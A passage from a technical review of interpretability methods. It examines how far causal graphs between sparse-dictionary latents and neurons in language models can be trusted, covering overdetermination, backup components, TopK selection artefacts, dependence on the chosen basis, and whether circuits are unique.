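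Random edges are too weak a baseline, however. In the causal graph, 72 latents have more than 1,000 edges each, while the median is 284. If latents that fire often have more edges of both kinds, the graphs will overlap at these hubs even if co-firing doesn't indicate which particular latents interact. A better baseline would shuffle the co-firing edges but keep the number of edges per latent the same.

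Another baseline should be the similarity between the latents' directions, which would show how much of the agreement comes from latents that simply persist from one layer to the next. That share may differ between models. In Geneformer, only 2% to 3% of latents closely match one in the next layer, while in GPT-2 small, nearly half the latents at some layers seem to persist. A good score could therefore mean much less on a language model than on Geneformer.

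Supporting and inhibitory edges also need separate scores, because a co-firing graph that keeps only high-PMI pairs will miss most of the inhibition. Edges within a position and edges that attention carries between positions need separate scores too.

The ablations also need checking, because the follow-up study used only 20 cells per latent, compared with 200 in the first. If a target's response varies randomly from cell to cell with a true average of zero, a sample of 20 will give a d beyond ±0.5 about 4% of the time. The rule about consistent signs lowers that figure, and many targets don't respond at all, but only about 2.5% of the possible pairs became edges, so a sizeable share of those could be noise. Repeating the ablations on cells not used to find either graph would show how many are. If the two sets of ablations agreed on only 60% of their edges, a co-firing graph shouldn't be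 expected to do better.

Some pairs need joint ablations, because a latent with a backup can look as if it has no influence. Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three latents with related functions and found that the combined effect was on average 0.59 times the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but each set had one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the first may have acted through the other two. In a pure chain, ablating any one latent has the same effect as ablating all three, so the ratio would be 0.33. Distinguishing a chain from a set of backups would require measuring whether ablating the first latent also switches off the second, which is the causal edge that the joint ablation was meant to test.

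## How far the causal graphs can themselves be trusted

The test proposed in the previous section uses ablations to judge co-firing graphs, which makes sense only if the graphs built from ablations are right. They may be wrong, because an ablation can miss real causes and can register effects that exist only in the dictionary. Using a different dictionary, or none, may also give a different graph.

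### Causes that a single ablation misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) starts from a puzzle about causation that philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one throw at a time finds that neither caused the breakage, because the other rock still breaks the bottle.

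Latents can behave the same way. Suppose latents A₁ and A₂ each add 4 to the input x of an MLP, which gives a later latent B an activation of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 3). B's activation rises with x until it reaches 3, then stays there.

| Ablated | Input to the MLP | B's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3 |
| A₁ | 4 | 3 |
| A₂ | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one latent at a time gives no edge from A₁ or A₂ to B, although B fires only because of them. Gradients also miss both edges, because B's activation is constant for inputs from 4 to 8, so even the average of ten gradients over that range is zero. If the three latents fire on the same tokens, a co-firing graph would include both edges and so be more accurate in this case.

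Mueller suggests switching latents on as well as off. On a text where neither A₁ nor A₂ fires, setting A₁ to 4 raises B from 0 to 3 and reveals the edge from A₁ to B. When the later latent reads the sum directly, attribution graphs are also less prone to the problem, because they list what each source adds to the latent's score, whether or not the latent would have fired without that source.

A backup component creates a similar blind spot, because it stays idle until another component fails, so ablating it in the intact model does nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied example in GPT-2 small, involving attention heads rather than latents. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model write "Mary", which it scores 2.57 higher than "John". Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28,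 because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A real backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method depends on knowing the main components in advance. In cases of overdetermination, they are hard to identify because ablating either cause alone does not reveal it.

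It is unclear how often either problem arises between latents. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so ablating one component at a time can find each one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, removed them, and searched again in what was left. It found no compact backup circuit, although the search could have missed one spread over many weak edges.

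The joint ablations in Geneformer also give little sign of hidden causes. Overdetermination and backups make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, as in the table above, where the sum is 0 and the joint effect is 3. Kendiukhov found that the joint effect was generally smaller than the sum, both for pairs of related latents and for the triples described earlier. Among the triples, it exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. The results therefore fit the chains suggested in the previous section better than they fit backups.

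A graph can also lack edges because of the measure used to build it. One of Marks and colleagues' circuits shows how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list. An important layer-3 latent, which promotes the next item in a sequence, has no incoming edges. Mueller rebuilt the circuit using that latent's activation as the measure instead of the model's output. In the new graph, layer-0 latents for particular numbers fed layer-1 latents for sequences of numbers, which fed layer-2 latents for increasing sequences. The original graph lacked these edges because the earlier latents had too little effect on the output. The rebuilt graph also included latents for bracketed citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than how the model counts.

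Even when every edge is correct, a path from latent A through B to C does not establish that A influences C. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and ducking saves the hiker's life. Each step really depends on the one before, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have lived without it. To claim that A influences C, a researcher has to ablate A and measure C.

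### When an ablation changes the dictionary's selection

The latents of a TopK dictionary compete for its k places. Karl Li studied what this does to graphs between two dictionaries in adjacent layers. Li defines a latent's margin as how far its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the selection changes. For a selected latent, the margin is its score minus the highest unselected score. For an unselected one, it is its score minus the lowest selected score, which makes it negative. (Zero replaces the comparison score if that score is negative.)

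Suppose the later dictionary has four latents and k = 2, and a researcher ablates an earlier latent that had been adding 0.3 to the score of Q:

| Latent | Score before | Margin | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Standard graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| R | 2.9 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
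| S | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q's score falls by more than its margin, so Q drops out and R takes its place. The standard graph predicts to first order how each score will change, then applies those changes only to the latents that were already active. It predicts that Q's activation will fall by 0.3 when it actually falls by 3, and it predicts no change in R. The error is 95% as large as the true change in activations, so the prediction is hardly better than assuming no change.

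Across five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next dictionary selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

Li addresses this with the margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to every score, including those of inactive latents, and then selects the top k again. In the example, it predicts the new activations exactly. In the dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

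The margin graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the ablation's effect on the model less accurately. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and compared the effect on verb agreement with that of the real ablation. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. The margin graph's error was also higher than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all.

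The toy example shows why. If the decoder directions of Q and R are perpendicular and of length 1, exchanging 3 units of Q for 2.9 units of R moves the reconstruction by √(3² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.2, while the model's own vector may have moved by as little as 0.3. In the real run, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the error from before the ablation, so the whole swap went into the model. In the public pairs, entering and leaving latents typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's vector changed. Much of a swap therefore changes how the dictionary describes the vector, with no matching change in the model.

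Rerunning the model exactly doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the ablation leaves Q's score unchanged and raises R's by 0.2, to 3.1. R then replaces Q among the active latents, so the experiment records an edge from the ablated latent to Q. That edge comes from the dictionary's selection rule, since nothing in the model acted on Q's direction. Recording changes in each latent's score as well as its activation would expose such edges, because the selection happens only after the encoder has computed the scores.

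Latents in ReLU dictionaries don't compete to be active, as TopK latents do. Li compared a ReLU pair with a TopK pair for the same model and layers, and the standard graph's median error was 0.075 with ReLU and 0.794 with TopK. Zeroing a latent still moved at least one ReLU latent across zero in 69% of cases. These crossings made up only 5% of the squared change, because a latent that has just crossed zero has a tiny activation. JumpReLU latents don't compete either, but their activations jump between zero and a threshold. The smoothness of the ReLU dictionaries came with worse reconstruction. They left 17% and 22% of the variance unexplained at the two layers, against 13% and 16% for TopK.

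In models this small, a researcher who only wants to know which latents an ablation changes has little need for a first-order graph, because exact interventions can be faster. At one token position, Li timed 48 exact interventions at 2.9 milliseconds on a GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### Graphs that depend on the chosen units

Li also trained several TopK dictionaries on the same two layers of Pythia-70M, changing only the random starting point. To compare their graphs, Li wrote each latent's direction in one dictionary as a combination of a few directions from another. When all latents were kept, one dictionary's translated graph reproduced 85% of the other's graph, measured by squared edge weights. When only active latents were kept, as is normal in attribution graphs, it reproduced 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73%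 of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. The two graphs therefore differed mostly in which latents had just made the cutoff.

Small changes to the text can also change many of the active latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that add up to five adjectives. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The latents for "yellow shovel" are therefore not just those for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". A TopK dictionary has to drop old latents to make room for new ones, but the same thing happened in Gemma dictionaries that don't fix the number of active latents. Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores close to zero on the noun, so most had faded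 below their thresholds and few had been strongly suppressed. An attribution graph for the longer sentence would then start from a different set of nodes, even though a person would say that the shovel is the same.

Averaging over many prompts can also hide latents that matter on only some of them. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had to name the first letter of words beginning with E. Over 5,000 prompts, two layer-5 latents had by far the largest average estimated effect on the answer, so a small circuit for the task would probably keep those two and discard the rest. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different latent had the largest estimated effect. These other latents rarely pointed in a similar direction to the main two, so a search for near-duplicates would have missed most of them. The experiment ranked latents by gradient and covered only one letter, so it shows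 how a circuit can go wrong on particular prompts but not how often this happens.

A latent can also have a clear meaning without affecting the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages. One language consists of arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes first, so the model has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. One SAE latent fired exactly when one more expression was needed. When the researchers set it to zero, to its highest value or to the negative of that value, the model still completed the test sequences with the right number of expressions. Changing a latent for adjectives in a simple English grammar also had essentially no visible effect.

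An ablation graph handles this case well because it would leave the counter latent out of any circuit for the output. A co-firing graph would connect it to everything else that tracks the count. But the null result doesn't show that the model ignores the count. If several latents carry it, clamping one may change nothing, as in the example of A₁ and A₂. Menon and colleagues think training should reward latents for having causal effects, and an early version of such a loss often produced latents that had them.

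The choice of latents over neurons is open to question. Marks and colleagues' main argument for latents was that their circuits for verb agreement needed far fewer latents than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons, but this one used the activations inside the MLP, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. It also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as fixed at the value it has on the prompt and needs only one backward pass. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits of latents. So part of the apparent advantage of latents came from which activations were counted as neurons and how effects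 were estimated.

They also tested the edges by removing them, a test that the faithfulness scores for sparse feature circuits did not include. Keeping about a tenth of the candidate edges between neurons preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. That was still roughly 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read.

Neurons and latents can give similar explanations of the same task. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups Anthropic had found in another model with cross-layer transcoders. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The match is encouraging, but the people who chose the 23 neurons knew which groups the earlier study had found.

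Some of the agreement may arise because transcoders partly rediscover the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for transcoder latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, these neuron-like latents were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half of the activity in late layers. They also made up most of the latents that reappeared when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start.

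They then compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. For a Gemma 3 model, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, the matrices of these responses, was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. This matters for attribution graphs, which route every path through transcoder latents as if the MLP worked that way. However, the comparison covers only small changes and mostly single-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show how misleading ablating the latents would be.

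Latents did better in other respects. They reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than neurons and captured narrow concepts that neurons miss. The researchers looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the target phrase for 76% of phrases, while the best neuron did so for almost none, so a graph of neurons would have no node for such a phrase.

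One response is to choose units whose connections are easy to read. Sparsely connected transcoders put a learned on-off switch on each virtual weight and penalise the number of switches that are on. The remaining connections are the same for every prompt, so no cutoff for weak edges is needed afterwards. In the version trained on Pythia-70M, the sparse network took only attention patterns and normalisation from the original model and computed the rest itself. The reliance on an ordinary transcoder described earlier comes from a proposed way to save memory. An extra training term kept the sparse network's activations close to those of an ordinary transcoder, to discourage it from computing the same output in a different way.

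Reconstruction improved as the transcoder used more connections, but it stayed poor even with all of them in use, because each layer passed its errors to the next. Many latents never fired. In a run where a typical latent was connected to about 100 others, a latent for capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs, and the developer doubted that the graph gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries. Latent splitting adds to the number of connections, since a latent that should need input from only one "animal" latent may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat". The graph also still depends on the choice of units, because the method favours dictionaries that need few connections, and the model's own computation may not be so sparsely connected.

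### What an intervention still establishes

These objections apply when a researcher describes the result of an intervention in terms of what the units mean. They do not make the result itself false. If the researcher sets certain units to certain values and the answer changes, those values caused the change on those prompts.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example using neurons. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and the result carried over to rephrased and new questions. But the answers barely changed when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. The neurons had almost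 the same activation on every question, so they could hardly carry information about a particular capital. The model needed them to be active, but the zeroing results don't show that they help it recall capitals.

Zero is a more natural value for latents than for neurons because most latents are usually off. A latent that stays on throughout every test prompt could still mislead in the same way, but swapping in its value from another prompt would reveal that.

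In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Copying the activations of twelve neurons from the simpler question about the country made Qwen3-1.7B answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three small models, such copying made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. Between one and eight neurons were enough to flip the preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough. The group therefore changes the answer, but it is not the only set of neurons that can. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

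Graphs of whole components are not unique either. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different edges, yet edges found with one set of words also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a core that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers that used two different mechanisms, and the same procedure detected the difference. Two causal graphs can therefore differ without the model working differently, at least when the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks.

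The same study shows that a circuit can easily score well even with wrong edges. A common test keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping only the selected edges lowered the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) tested how much circuits of latents change with the prompts used to build them. It built circuits in Gemma 2 2B for steering the model away from toxic text and from sycophancy, using two random draws of example prompts for each. The edges overlapped only moderately between draws, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors made from the circuits were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and their effect on the model hardly varied. Each vector averages the directions of the latents in its circuit, so it is insensitive to which edges the circuit contains.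 The vectors are reliable for steering, but their success is no evidence that the edges are right.
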